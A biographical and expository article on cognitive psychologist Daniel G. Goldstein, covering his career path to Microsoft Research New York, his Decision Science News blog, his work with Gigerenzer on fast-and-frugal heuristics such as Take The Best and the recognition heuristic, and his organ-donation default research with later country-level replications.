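# Daniel G. Goldstein: his career and work from fast-and-frugal heuristics to Microsoft Research New York

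## Career, posts and the Decision Science News blog

Daniel G. Goldstein is an American cognitive psychologist who studies how people make decisions and manages research at Microsoft Research in New York City. His first degree was in computer science, which he has continued to use in his psychology research. Early on he wrote theories of human judgment as computer programs, and later he ran psychology experiments on websites. He is probably best known for helping to found the study of fast-and-frugal heuristics with the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in the 1990s, and for a short paper on organ donation and defaults that he and Eric Johnson of Columbia University published in *Science* in 2003. A default is the option that takes effect if a person makes no active choice.

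A heuristic is a simple rule for making a judgment or choice that ignores some of the available information, such as picking the restaurant with the longer queue. A fast-and-frugal heuristic is specified precisely enough to run on a computer and needs little information or calculation. The work builds on bounded rationality, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that people decide with limited time, knowledge and computing power, in environments whose structure they can exploit. On that view, ignoring information can be sensible, and whether a rule works depends on where a person uses it.

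Goldstein's later work relies more on randomized experiments, in which researchers assign people by chance to different conditions, such as two versions of a form. Because the assignment is random, the form is the likely cause if the groups then behave differently. He has run many of these experiments at corporate research laboratories, where staff study scientific questions and publish papers much as university researchers do, usually without having to turn each project into a product.

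### From Wisconsin to Yahoo

In his current CV Goldstein gives these degrees and posts:

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Bachelor's degree in computer science, University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| 1997 | Doctorate in psychology, University of Chicago |
| 1997 | Research scientist, Max Planck Institute, Munich |
| 1998 | Visiting scholar, Stanford University and Harvard University |
| 1999 | Research scientist, Max Planck Institute, Berlin |
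| 2000 | Director of business development and products, Fatwire, New York |
| 2002 | Research scientist, Center for the Decision Sciences, Columbia University |
| 2005–2010 | Assistant professor of marketing, London Business School |
| 2009–2012 | Principal research scientist, Yahoo Research, New York |
| 2012–2021 | Senior principal researcher, Microsoft Research, New York |
| 2018–2021 | Assistant managing director of the same laboratory |
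| 2018– | Distinguished scholar and adjunct professor, Wharton School, University of Pennsylvania |
| 2021–2025 | Senior principal research manager, Microsoft Research, New York |
| 2025– | Partner research manager, Microsoft Research, New York |

In a 2017 version of his CV, Goldstein lists a second major at Wisconsin, comparative literature, and dates his master's degree at Chicago to 1994 and his arrival in Munich as a doctoral student to 1995. Gigerenzer, who supervised the doctorate, was by then running a research group in Munich, the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition (the ABC group), which moved to Berlin in 1997. Goldstein's thesis used computer simulations to compare simple decision rules with more elaborate ones. It won him the Otto Hahn Medal, a prize of the Max Planck Society, the German research organization to which the Munich and Berlin institutes belong.

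Goldstein seems more fairly described as an early member of the ABC group than as a co-founder, though some accounts say he and Gigerenzer started it together. He was in Munich early enough to have been there near the group's beginning, but as a doctoral student in a group his supervisor led. In *CV*, an older first-person account of his career, he claimed only to have been "one of the seven research scientists" in Berlin.

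He spent the first half of 1998 at Stanford, where he began working with the finance scholar and Nobel laureate William Sharpe on a tool to help people plan their investments. He spent the second half in Harvard's psychology department as a guest of Dan Gilbert. After another period in Berlin, he left research, and from 2000 to 2002 he was a director at Fatwire, a New York company that made software for managing website content.

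He came back to join Columbia's Center for the Decision Sciences, where he worked with Eric Johnson and Elke Weber and ran experiments on investors' attitudes to risk and loss. The organ-donation paper also dates from this time. He then moved to London Business School, in 2004 according to the older account and in 2005 according to his current CV. The later date is safer because the list of courses he taught there begins in 2005. He was a marketing professor and taught marketing strategy to MBA students, and the school gave him its award for teaching a core course in 2008–2009.

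Yahoo hired Goldstein in 2009 for a New York group working on microeconomics and social systems. The company had been recruiting academics for some years, including the economist Preston McAfee, from the California Institute of Technology, to lead its microeconomics research, and the sociologist Duncan Watts, from Columbia, to study social networks. IT World Canada, reporting on those two appointments, described a common worry that other companies would profit from a corporate laboratory's inventions. Xerox's research center in Palo Alto invented several key features of modern computing in the 1970s, but Apple and others made the money. To avoid this, Google placed most of its researchers inside product groups, while Yahoo chose a separate laboratory. Yahoo also gathered more than 12 terabytes of new data every day on what people did online, a resource few universities could offer a social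 scientist.

### The founding of Microsoft Research New York

In March 2012 the head of Yahoo's laboratories, Prabhakar Raghavan, left for Google, according to Daily Research News Online's *Microsoft Hires Yahoo! Researchers for New NYC Lab* (2012). Yahoo's chief scientist, Raghu Ramakrishnan, went to Microsoft the same month. Redmond Channel Partner's *Yahoo Loses Chief Scientist to Microsoft* (2012) reported his move, along with rumors that the new chief executive, Scott Thompson, was about to make deep cuts to the research division and that Yahoo would probably lay off its New York researchers. On April 4 Thompson cut about 2,000 jobs, 14 percent of the staff, according to eWeek's *Yahoo Layoff Ax Falls on 2,000 Employees* (2012).

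Yahoo did not in the end fire the New York group. Its members had been looking hard for other employers, and many took offers from Microsoft, which announced a new laboratory on the evening of May 2 and opened it on May 3. In Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab*, Knies counted it as the company's thirteenth research laboratory. Its 15 founding researchers worked at first out of Microsoft's New York sales office.

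The managing director was Jennifer Chayes, a mathematical physicist who had founded Microsoft Research New England, near Boston, in 2008 and now ran both places. David Pennock, a computer scientist who worked on prediction markets, became assistant managing director and handled the day-to-day running. Chayes, in *Microsoft Research New York City*, her review of the first year, named the founding researchers by field:

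- **Economics:** David Pennock, Sébastien Lahaie, Justin Rao, David Rothschild and Giro Cavallo.
- **Computational and behavioral social science:** Duncan Watts, Dan Goldstein, Sharad Goel, Sid Suri and Jake Hofman.
- **Machine learning:** John Langford, Miro Dudik and Alekh Agarwal.
- **Information retrieval** (the science behind search engines): Fernando Diaz and Elad Yom-Tov.

Nearly all of Microsoft Research New York's first researchers came from Yahoo, though the counts vary. Chayes wrote only "most" in *Start Spreading the News … Announcing Microsoft Research New York City!*. AllThingsD's *Microsoft Hires 14 Yahoo Researchers to Kick-Start New NYC Research Lab* gave the number as 14, and the computer science blog Computational Complexity gave it as 13. On either count, The New York Times' *Microsoft Taps Yahoo Scientists for New York Research Lab* was accurate in calling the laboratory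 "essentially a transplanted team from Yahoo". Chayes preferred to describe 15 individual hires, "some of which became available because there were some problems at Yahoo".

Computer scientists had mixed feelings about it. The Computational Complexity post expressed pleasure at the new jobs and regret that another company was giving up on basic research. A commenter who was leaving Yahoo replied that this went too far, since the Barcelona group was largely intact. The move changed Goldstein's employer more than his work. He kept his close colleagues, including Suri and Hofman, and Microsoft could offer data from its Bing search engine, Skype and the Xbox game network.

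By May 2014 the laboratory had grown to 19 researchers and had a permanent home in Manhattan's Flatiron District, according to Microsoft Research. Microsoft Research also said that year that the laboratory had started with a dozen researchers, not 15.

### His role at Microsoft

Goldstein's title in the 2017 CV is principal researcher. In the current one he is a senior principal researcher for the whole stretch from 2012 to 2021, so he has presumably folded a promotion into a single line. In 2018 he took on the assistant managing director's job, which Pennock had held at the opening, and since 2021 his posts have been managerial and have sat in a group named Economics and Computation. The promotion to partner research manager came in 2025. ("Partner" is a senior grade of employee at Microsoft and has nothing to do with owning the firm.)

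On his home page, Goldstein writes that he oversees two areas, Economics and Computation and Computational Social Science, and that he works on "human and AI decision making in economics and business". His title had not changed as of September 2026, according to his Microsoft Research profile, *Dan Goldstein*. Microsoft Research's *Economics and Computation* lists that group under the company's New England laboratory and includes Goldstein alongside economists and computer scientists such as Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier, Markus Mobius and Eleanor Dillon.

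Hofman, who is also in the group, is a founding member of the New York laboratory, according to Math for America's *Jake Hofman*. He directs its Data Science Summer School for students, where Goldstein volunteered from 2016 to 2024. He is also Goldstein's most frequent recent collaborator and has co-authored most of the articles Goldstein has published since 2020. Rothschild, another of the original 15, co-authored many of the newest articles, including several on people who use AI. Gigerenzer and Johnson were Goldstein's main collaborators in earlier decades.

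### Decision Science News

Goldstein has edited the blog Decision Science News since 2004. On its *About DSN* page, he describes it as a website about decision research in fields from marketing and medicine to computer science and public policy. He says sponsors and donations cover its costs. Readers can get it by email once a week.

The oldest post, headed "Do Defaults Save Lives?" and dated June 22, 2004, announces the organ-donation paper that Goldstein and Johnson had published the previous fall. The other posts from that summer are conference notices and a short reference entry on decision theory; the last on the same archive page is Decision Science News' *Encyclopedia* (2004). In 2005 Goldstein added a guide for doctoral students applying for jobs as marketing professors, which he updated and reprinted for years.

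By the mid-2010s, Goldstein was using Decision Science News to test rules of thumb against downloaded or simulated data, and he attached his code so that readers could check the results. In *Rules of thumb to predict how long you will live* (October 15, 2014), he tested a rule he had heard from a doctor, which estimates a patient's remaining years by subtracting the patient's age from 100 and dividing by two. Goldstein compared the rule with US government figures for every age from 30 to 110. It did well between 65 and 95 and badly at other ages, and the explanation was that the doctor worked in a nursing home.

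Goldstein then looked for a better rule that a person could still work out in their head. One candidate was to subtract 80 percent of your age from 72 if you are under 85, or 20 percent of your age from 22 if you are 85 or older. For a 70-year-old, the doctor's rule gives 15 years and the new one gives 16. For a 30-year-old, the doctor's rule gives 35 years and the new one gives 48, while the official figure is about 50. On average, the new rule missed the official estimates by less than a year. Goldstein cautions in the post that these figures are averages, and that the 90 percent range around his own expected age at death was roughly 40 years wide.

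In a Decision Science News post of June 17, 2016 (on the same archive page as *How many calories should you eat per day?*, 2016), Goldstein tested a shortcut for estimating a standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. The shortcut is to subtract the smallest number from the largest and divide by four. He drew random samples from four differently shaped distributions and compared the shortcut with the true calculation. With 30 to 40 numbers, the average error was under 10 percent for three of the shapes and above 15 percent for the fourth, the uniform distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely. A larger sample would not eliminate the error for the uniform distribution. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289, while the shortcut's estimate approaches 1/4 as the sample grows, which is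 13.4 percent too low.

Ten days later he wrote about Britain's vote to leave the European Union. A few hours before the result was certain, a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, had put the chance of a vote to leave at 10 percent. Commentators took this as a failure. Goldstein replied that events a market rates at 10 percent should happen one time in ten, and that if they never happened, the market's probabilities would be wrong. He supported this with a chart of close to 500 forecasts from one such market, in which the stated chances closely matched the actual frequencies. This is a fair defense of the markets' general record, although it can't show that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate that night.

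In a lighter post in August 2014, Goldstein nominated a guava-paste and cheese sandwich as the optimal food for decision scientists because, he said, they can eat it neatly at a desk.

The blog has since slowed considerably. It carried ten posts between August 9 and October 15, 2014, whereas the ten most recent as of June 2026 go back to July 2024. Eight of those do little more than announce a new issue of a newsletter, including Decision Science News' *The Society for Judgment and Decision Making Newsletter is ready for download* (2026), from May 31. The other two advertise a summer school in Berlin and a teaching job in Michigan. The change was already apparent by late 2023. In *The SJDM Newsletter is ready for download*, Goldstein (2023) told readers in a few lines that the issue contained the program for a conference twelve days away, and signed off as newsletter editor.

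### The Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and advice to governments

The newsletter belongs to the Society for Judgment and Decision Making (SJDM), the academic society of the field in which Goldstein trained. When he analyzed its membership list in October 2014, he counted 1,714 people in 39 countries, with 70 percent of the members in the United States. He sat on SJDM's executive board from 2007 to 2010 and again from 2013 to 2016, and served as president in 2015–2016.

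He has edited the newsletter far longer. The Society for Judgment and Decision Making says he started in 2006, while Goldstein says 2007. He was still editor in June 2026, when the Society for Judgment and Decision Making (2026) listed him on the masthead of volume 45. That issue contained featured research papers, announcements, jobs and conferences. The society also directs its members to Decision Science News for deadlines and job notices, so the blog has partly become an extension of the newsletter.

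Since 2011 he has also sat on the academic advisory panel of the UK's Behavioural Insights Team, which the British government set up to apply findings about human behavior to public policy. He had already spoken at the European Commission in 2008 about defaults, at a British Treasury conference in 2009 about what decision research could do for policy, and at the US Treasury in 2010 about making mortgage disclosures easier to understand. In 2014 he gave a talk on long-term financial behavior for the Dutch Ministry of Finance, with Queen Máxima in the audience.

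## Computer simulations of simple decision rules

A statistician predicting a city's population would collect every relevant fact, weight each one by how well it predicts, and add up the results. Many psychologists of the early 1990s thought of human judgment as a less reliable version of this procedure. In his doctoral thesis, Goldstein asked whether a rule that bases each decision on a single fact could do as well as methods that use all the relevant facts.

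Goldstein summarizes the thesis as showing that simple rules performed as well as more sophisticated methods that used three times the information, and that missing knowledge was an advantage for the best of the simple rules. He and Gigerenzer published this work in two *Psychological Review* articles, in 1996 and 2002.

### Take The Best

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) used the task of judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They used nine cues and the 83 cities with over 100,000 people. A cue is a known fact, such as whether a city has a top-league soccer team, that helps predict something unknown. A cue's validity is how often it gives the correct answer when it tells two cities apart. The soccer cue has a validity of 87 percent because when only one city of a pair has a team, that city is the larger one 87 percent of the time.

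Their rule, Take The Best, works like this:

1. If you recognize only one of the two cities, choose it. If you recognize neither, guess.
2. If you recognize both, recall what you know about each on the most valid cue.
3. If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, or you don't know whether it does, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise go on to the next most valid cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

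Someone who knows all the facts could use Take The Best to judge whether Hamburg or Cologne has more people. The first four cues don't distinguish the cities, because neither is the national capital and both have hosted an exposition, have a top-league soccer team, and are on the Intercity rail line. The fifth cue is whether the city is a state capital. Only Hamburg is, so Take The Best correctly picks Hamburg and stops there. The sixth cue would have favored Cologne, because large German cities tend to have one-letter license plate codes and only Cologne has one. A person who just counted the positive facts would have to guess, since each city has five.

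Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that should do better, and programmed five of them. The most demanding was multiple regression, the standard statistical technique for finding the best weight for each cue while allowing for overlap between cues. They then simulated 504 kinds of people, who recognized anywhere from none to all 83 of the cities and knew between 0 and 100 percent of the facts about those they recognized. For each method, 500 simulated people of each kind answered all 3,403 possible pairs, a total of about 858 million questions.

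They also needed the simulated people to recognize a realistic set of cities. In a pilot survey of 26 Chicago undergraduates, a city that students recognized was larger than one they didn't in about 80 percent of comparisons, so the simulation used that figure.

| Method | How it decides | Correct, average over all levels of knowledge | Correct when people know every fact about the cities they recognize |
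|---|---|---|---|
| Take The Best | First cue that separates the cities, in order of validity | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Weighted tallying | Adds up the validities of the positive facts | 65.8% | 69.3% |
| Multiple regression | Best-fitting weights for all cues | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Tallying | Counts the positive facts | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Minimalist | Like Take The Best, but tries cues in random order | 64.7% | 67.4% |
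| Take The Last | Like Take The Best, but starts with the cue that worked last time | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Weighted linear model | Adds positive facts and subtracts negative ones, by validity | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Unit-weight linear model | The same, with equal weights | 62.1% | 62.2% |

(The scores are low because the averages include people who had heard of few or no German cities and mostly had to guess.)

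Take The Best tied with three of its five rivals on accuracy, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein declared it the winner because it was faster. It looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per question, while the rivals always used all 20 (nine cues and recognition for each of two cities). Regression also had an advantage that no person would have, because the program calculated its weights from the cities' true populations.

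The two linear models did worse than the top four mainly because they often rated a city the person knew below one the person had never heard of. Most German cities lack most of the nine features, and these models subtract points for missing features. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein reran them with the rule "choose the city you recognize" built in, the gap disappeared. Whether a method used one reason or many had little to do with the gap. Recognition evidently mattered a great deal, and it became the subject of the second article.

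They also describe mistakenly testing the cities in a fixed order at first, pairing the largest with all the others, then the second largest, and so on. Take The Last beat every other strategy by about 10 percentage points, because a cue that had just favored the larger city was likely to favor it again on the next question. They put the pairs in random order and reran the competition.

### The recognition heuristic and the less-is-more effect

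The recognition heuristic is the first step of Take The Best, used alone. In the version of Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), if a person recognizes one of two objects and not the other, they infer that the recognized one has the higher value. This only makes sense where recognition goes along with the thing to be judged. The measure of that is the recognition validity,

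α = R/(R + W),

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong inferences the heuristic would make over all pairs in which the person recognizes exactly one object. In a survey of 20 Berlin residents, α averaged 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities, 0.85 for the highest mountains and only 0.64 for the largest seas.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer argue that people are more likely to recognize larger cities because those cities get more news coverage. For the 83 German cities, the number of *Chicago Tribune* articles mentioning a city had a correlation of 0.70 with its population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognized it.

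Suppose now that someone recognizes n out of N objects and answers questions about every possible pair. Some pairs contain one recognized object, and the person gets a share α of those right. Some contain none, and guessing gets half of them right. In the remaining pairs the person recognizes both objects and has to use other knowledge, which gives the right answer with probability β. The expected share of correct answers is each success rate multiplied by how often that sort of pair comes up:

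f(n) = 2 · (n/N) · ((N − n)/(N − 1)) · α + ((N − n)/N) · ((N − n − 1)/(N − 1)) · ½ + (n/N) · ((n − 1)/(N − 1)) · β

Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate it with three Parisian sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. The youngest has heard of none of them and gets 50 percent by guessing. The eldest has heard of all 100, so she can never use the recognition heuristic and gets 60 percent. The middle sister has heard of 50, and her three terms, 0.404, 0.124 and 0.148, add up to 67.6 percent. Her expected score would peak at 68.1 percent if she knew 60 cities, then fall with each new name she learned.

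In this less-is-more effect, someone who knows less makes more accurate inferences than someone who knows more. If α and β stay constant as n changes, the effect occurs whenever α is greater than β. With each newly recognized name, some questions that could have been answered by recognition alone now require other knowledge, which is less reliable.

In real learning, α and β wouldn't stay constant, so Goldstein and Gigerenzer ran a simulation that learned the 83 German cities in order of how many Chicago students had heard of them. When the program learned two facts about each city (whether it had hosted an exposition and whether it had a top-league soccer team), it scored lower after learning all 83 cities than after learning 23. With all nine cues this effect nearly vanished, though 24 points on the learning curve were still higher than the last one. The effect therefore doesn't depend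 on α and β being constant, but it shrinks as people learn more useful facts.

### Experiments with people

The 2002 article also reports experiments, mostly with University of Chicago students. In one, 22 students compared pairs of large German cities and separately marked the cities they had heard of. When they recognized only one city in a pair, they chose it 90 percent of the time on average, and every student did so at least 73 percent of the time.

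Goldstein and Gigerenzer then gave people a reason not to rely on recognition. They taught 21 students that German cities with top-league soccer teams tend to be larger, and that certain well-known cities have no team. The students still chose those cities over ones they had never heard of in 273 of 296 cases, or 92 percent. Goldstein and Gigerenzer took this to mean that people who use the heuristic ignore conflicting information.

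That seems too strong, because the conflicting information was weak. From what the students had learned, an unfamiliar city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team, and a city with a team was larger 78 percent of the time. If the other cases were 50-50, the unfamiliar city had about a 56 percent chance of being the larger one. A student who thought recognition was right 80 percent of the time could have weighed both pieces of evidence and still chosen the familiar city.

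The evidence for less-is-more effects in people is weaker than the mathematical case for them. In one experiment, 52 American students did about equally well on pairs of American cities (71.1 percent correct) and pairs of German cities (71.4 percent), although it's surprising that they did no better on their own country. In another, 16 Munich residents answered questions about American cities once a week for four weeks. The repeated testing made unfamiliar names feel familiar, and accuracy on questions repeated from the first week fell from 74.8 to 71.3 percent. The drop was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

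The journal later published a correction stating that the studies in Goldstein and Gigerenzer's article overlap with those in an earlier paper and in a chapter of *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, so treating the three as separate evidence would count some experiments twice. This 1999 book by Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC group collected the group's early work. Goldstein co-wrote several chapters, including one on picking stocks by how many people recognize the company.

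### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

The 1996 competition used the same 83 cities to set each method's weights or order of cues and to test it. A method can do well on such a test by picking up accidents of the data that won't recur, which statisticians call overfitting. A better test uses some of the cases to set up each method and the others to test it.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated simple decision rules in another chapter of the 1999 book, using 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school dropout rates. Each set had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. *One-Reason Decision Making*, a 2008 summary by Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, describes one of the data sets in detail. The task was to say which of two American cities had the higher rate of homelessness, using six cues such as rent control and unemployment.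 Half of the 50 cities served as training data and the other half as test data.

Multiple regression fitted the training cities best, but Take The Best was more accurate on the new cities. The two simplest rules looked up 2.1 and 2.4 cues on average, while regression used all six. The same pattern held on average across the 20 data sets. The simulations treated every object as recognized, so the recognition heuristic played no part. This makes them much better evidence for deciding on one reason than the 1996 result was.

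This is probably because regression has to estimate a weight for every cue while allowing for correlations between cues, and with a few dozen cases those estimates are partly noise. Take The Best needs only a rough ranking of the cues, and the most valid cues tend to stay valid in new data. In the German cities data, the cue order that best fit the training half did worse on the other half than the simple order by validity.

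Gigerenzer and colleagues also described when Take The Best should do well. In some environments, each cue matters more than all the less important cues together, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Later cues then cannot overturn the first, so no weighted sum can beat Take The Best. Four of the 20 data sets had this structure. When many useful cues have similar strength, adding them up works better. A Bayesian network, a computationally heavy model of how the cues depend on each other, predicted up to three percentage points better than Take The Best on average.

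### Do people actually think this way?

A simulation can show that a rule would work if people used it, but not that people use it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein acknowledged in 1996 that they were assuming, for the moment, that Take The Best describes people correctly. They called their result an "existence proof" that a mind can succeed without meeting the classical standards of rational inference.

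In *Fast, frugal, and rational* (2003), Chater, Oaksford and colleagues challenged both the conclusion and the choice of rival models. They tested other models from cognitive science on the city task, including a neural network, a decision tree and a model that compares each new case with remembered ones. Take The Best did well, but not noticeably better than these. They also argued that rational norms are still needed to explain why a simple rule succeeds where it does. The comparison doesn't undermine the existence proof, which needs only one simple rule that works. But if several quite different models do equally well, accuracy is no reason to think that people use Take The Best in particular. A later defense by Gigerenzer and Brighton, *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), emphasized the more general claim that using less information can improve accuracy.

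Michael Dougherty, Ana Franco-Watkins and Rick Thomas objected in 2008 that the heuristics are psychologically implausible. They argued that to rank cues by validity, people would need to have automatically kept count of how often each cue had been right. Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Goldstein replied that only a few of the heuristics rank cues at all, and that people can get a ranking from evolution, from other people or from their own experience without keeping such counts. This reply makes the heuristics more plausible, but it shifts much of the difficulty to getting the cues in order, a step the 1996 simulation left out by giving the program the correct order.

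The longest dispute has been over whether people ignore everything else once they recognize an object. Oppenheimer (2003) pointed out that people who choose Berlin over an unknown city may do so because they know Berlin is large, not just because they have heard of it. He paired invented place names with real towns that people knew to be small, and people often chose the invented name. One answer, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer had already given in their 2002 article, is that the heuristic is for uncertain inferences and doesn't apply when people have definite knowledge. But in the same article they also granted that people may recognize an object because it is small, and stated that the heuristic still predicts they will choose it. Oppenheimer's result counts against that prediction. By 2011 one journal had given three special issues to the heuristic, and Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Beauty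 of simple models*, welcomed work on its boundary conditions. Recognition seems to be a strong cue that people often follow, but the claim that they consider nothing else seems to hold in fewer situations than the first experiments suggested.

There is some evidence that people change rules to suit the situation. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. At first only about 30 percent of choices fitted Take The Best. The share rose when feedback rewarded one-reason decisions and fell when it rewarded weighing all the cues. In another study, people had to pick the most profitable of four companies. A one-reason rule best predicted their choices when they had 20 seconds, and a rule that added up several advantages did so when they had 50.

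### Simple rules for expert decisions

Whether people naturally use simple rules matters less if the aim is to give them one. In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020), Goldstein and four co-authors wanted scoring rules that a judge or doctor could apply in their head. One co-author was Sharad Goel, a fellow founder of the Microsoft laboratory who had moved to Stanford.

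In their method, a computer selects a handful of the most useful factors, runs a regression on those factors alone, and scales and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. If the regression gives weights of 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3, and the largest weight allowed is 3, scaling turns them into 3, −1.25 and 0.75, which round to 3, −1 and 1. The user adds up the points that apply and compares the total with a cutoff.

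Jung and colleagues tested this on 21 public data sets, mostly with yes-or-no questions such as whether a tumor is malignant. They measured how often a method ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which would be 50 percent by chance. Rules with at most five factors averaged 87 percent, about the same as ordinary regression models that used every factor. Random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, averaged 92 percent. Five points is a large loss for a high-volume decision made by computer, but it may not be for a doctor working without one.

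Jung and colleagues also studied more than 100,000 decisions by judges on whether to release defendants before trial. They estimated that with a simple rule, judges could detain a third fewer people while more defendants turned up in court. The result is an estimate because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. They also checked how far hidden differences between defendants could change the result.

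These rules are related to Take The Best, but they add up several reasons instead of deciding on one. This makes them closer to tallying, one of the competing methods that tied with Take The Best in 1996. The more durable finding from this line of work may be that a few well-chosen cues are enough to decide fairly well, whether a person takes them one at a time or adds them up.

### The terms he coined

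Goldstein says he coined "fast and frugal", "Take The Best", "one-reason decision making" and "the recognition heuristic", and jokes that the terms "are far better known than I am". "Fast and frugal" appeared in *The New Yorker* in 2004 and in Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink* in 2005, both times without credit to him.

Goldstein's dates for the two terms differ slightly between sources. On his older academic page, "fast and frugal" first appears in the title of a 1995 talk, while in Decision Science News' *Fame at last* (2004) he says he came up with it "in 1994 or so". These can both be true if he had the phrase for a year before using it in public. He also gives *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* as the first use of "the recognition heuristic", but his current CV lists an earlier conference paper, from 1998, with those words in its title. The 1996 article called the same idea the "recognition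 principle".

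## Country records and choice experiments on defaults and saving

After joining Eric Johnson and Elke Weber at Columbia in 2002, Goldstein turned from simulated decisions to choices that real people make or put off. He and Johnson studied defaults and worked with William Sharpe on saving for retirement, which Goldstein continued to study at London Business School. Weber, Johnson and Goldstein also co-wrote a 2007 paper on how people weigh immediate rewards against later ones. The work on defaults has some continuity with his earlier research on heuristics, because accepting a default is one of the simplest decision rules.

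### Why people keep the default

Many people have no settled view on a question until someone asks them, and the form of the question then affects the answer. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, gave three reasons why the default has an advantage. One is that keeping it takes no work, while switching may mean filling in a form and thinking about something unpleasant. Another is that people may read the default as advice from whoever set it.

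The third reason is that the default is usually the status quo, so switching means giving something up. Psychologists have found that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, a tendency they call loss aversion. A person who signs up as an organ donor gains the satisfaction of helping but has to picture their body no longer intact, and the loss matters more to them. Someone who is already a donor would lose that satisfaction by opting out.

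Johnson and Goldstein took two of their examples from personal finance. In the first, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both offered drivers a cheaper car insurance policy without the right to sue for pain and suffering. The cheaper policy was the default in New Jersey, where 79 percent of drivers chose it. Pennsylvania's default was the full right to sue, which 70 percent of drivers chose. In the second, a company raised its default pension contribution from zero to 3 percent of pay, and the share of new employees who saved anything rose from 31 to 86 percent. But fewer of them saved more than 3 percent, so a low default can also lead some people to save less.

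### Do Defaults Save Lives?

Every country must decide how to treat people who never say whether they want to donate their organs. Under an opt-in law (explicit consent), only people who sign up are donors, while under an opt-out law (presumed consent), everyone is a donor unless they refuse. Johnson and Goldstein compared the two systems in three ways in "Do Defaults Save Lives?" (*Science*, 2003).

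Johnson and Goldstein first asked 161 people online to imagine deciding whether to be a donor. The opt-in group read that they had just moved to a state where people were not donors by default, and the opt-out group read that they had moved to one where people were. A neutral group had to choose without a default. In the opt-in group, 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent in the opt-out group and 79 percent in the neutral group. Participants could change their status with one mouse click, so effort explains little of the difference. The neutral result suggests that most people are willing to be donors when asked, and that an opt-in system fails to record this. But the choices were hypothetical, and the percentages are rough because the 161 participants were split among three groups.

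For the second comparison, they collected consent rates from European countries. In the opt-in countries, the share of people registered as donors was 4 percent in Denmark, 12 percent in Germany, 17 percent in the United Kingdom and 28 percent in the Netherlands. In the opt-out countries, the share who had not refused was 86 percent in Sweden and at least 98 percent in Austria, Belgium, France, Hungary, Poland and Portugal. The Dutch rate did not rise after a mailing of more than 12 million letters in a country of 15.8 million people.

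The 12 percent of Germans who were donors had opted in. Nearly all Austrians were counted as donors because they had not opted out, so the Austrian rate is weak evidence of how many people there wanted to donate. When Virginia required people to choose, about 24 percent declined to state a preference.

Consent on a register doesn't guarantee a transplant, either. Families may object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and the organs may not suit anyone who is waiting. The third comparison therefore used the number of people whose organs doctors actually removed after death, from 1991 to 2001. After adjusting for transplant facilities, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out laws and 14.1 under opt-in laws, a difference of 16.3 percent (p < 0.02). They also cited a study by Gimbel and colleagues, which covered more of Eastern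 Europe and estimated a difference of 56.5 percent. (The abstract of the 2004 article has the result backwards, with higher rates for opt-in countries.)

Countries with opt-out laws had about six times the registered consent but only about a sixth more donors. The law might not have caused even the smaller difference, because countries choose their own laws and a regression can adjust only for measured differences.

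Johnson and Goldstein recognized that either default has drawbacks. An opt-in system leaves out willing people who never sign up, and patients may die for lack of their organs, while an opt-out system may count people as donors against their wishes. If the 79 percent in the neutral group is a fair guide, the first mistake would affect more people, but that doesn't settle which is worse.

### What happened when countries changed their laws

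A better test is to follow the same country before and after it switches to opt-out. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*. They started with 39 opt-out countries, but most had switched before good records began or had presumed consent in practice before the law changed.

In the five remaining countries, the odds of donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year regardless of the law. After adjusting for that trend and for COVID-19, Dallacker and colleagues estimated that the switch was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the odds of donation. The 95 percent interval ran from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise, so an increase of 16 percent looks very unlikely for these countries. They also found no sign of a gradual improvement after the switch.

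Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, added a comparison group, comparing six countries that switched to opt-out between 2005 and 2021 with 18 that kept opt-in laws. On average, the switching countries gained 1.21 more deceased donors per million people than the other 18, a difference that was not statistically significant (95 percent interval −0.70 to 3.12). The 2003 estimate of 2.3 extra donors per million falls inside that interval, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit. Results varied widely by country, with gains of about five donors per million in Argentina and Wales and a loss of about three in England.

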